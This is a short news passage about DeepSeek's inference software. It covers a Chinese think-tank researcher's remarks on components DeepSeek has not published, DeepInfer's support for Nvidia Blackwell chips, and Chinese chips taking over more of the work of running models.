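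Other companies can't yet copy the whole service. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese think tank CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that DeepSeek had not fully published several components, including the distributed cache and the software that balances load between copies of the model. Much of the measured speed depends on the cache.

DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which shows that DeepSeek has not abandoned Nvidia's platform. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek has any of the chips, since developers outside China can use the software too.

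Zhong expects Chinese chips to take over more of the work of running models, which is easier to move because the parameters stay fixed and engineers can tune the software around them. Zhong thinks this would free up some high-end computing power to develop the next generation of models.
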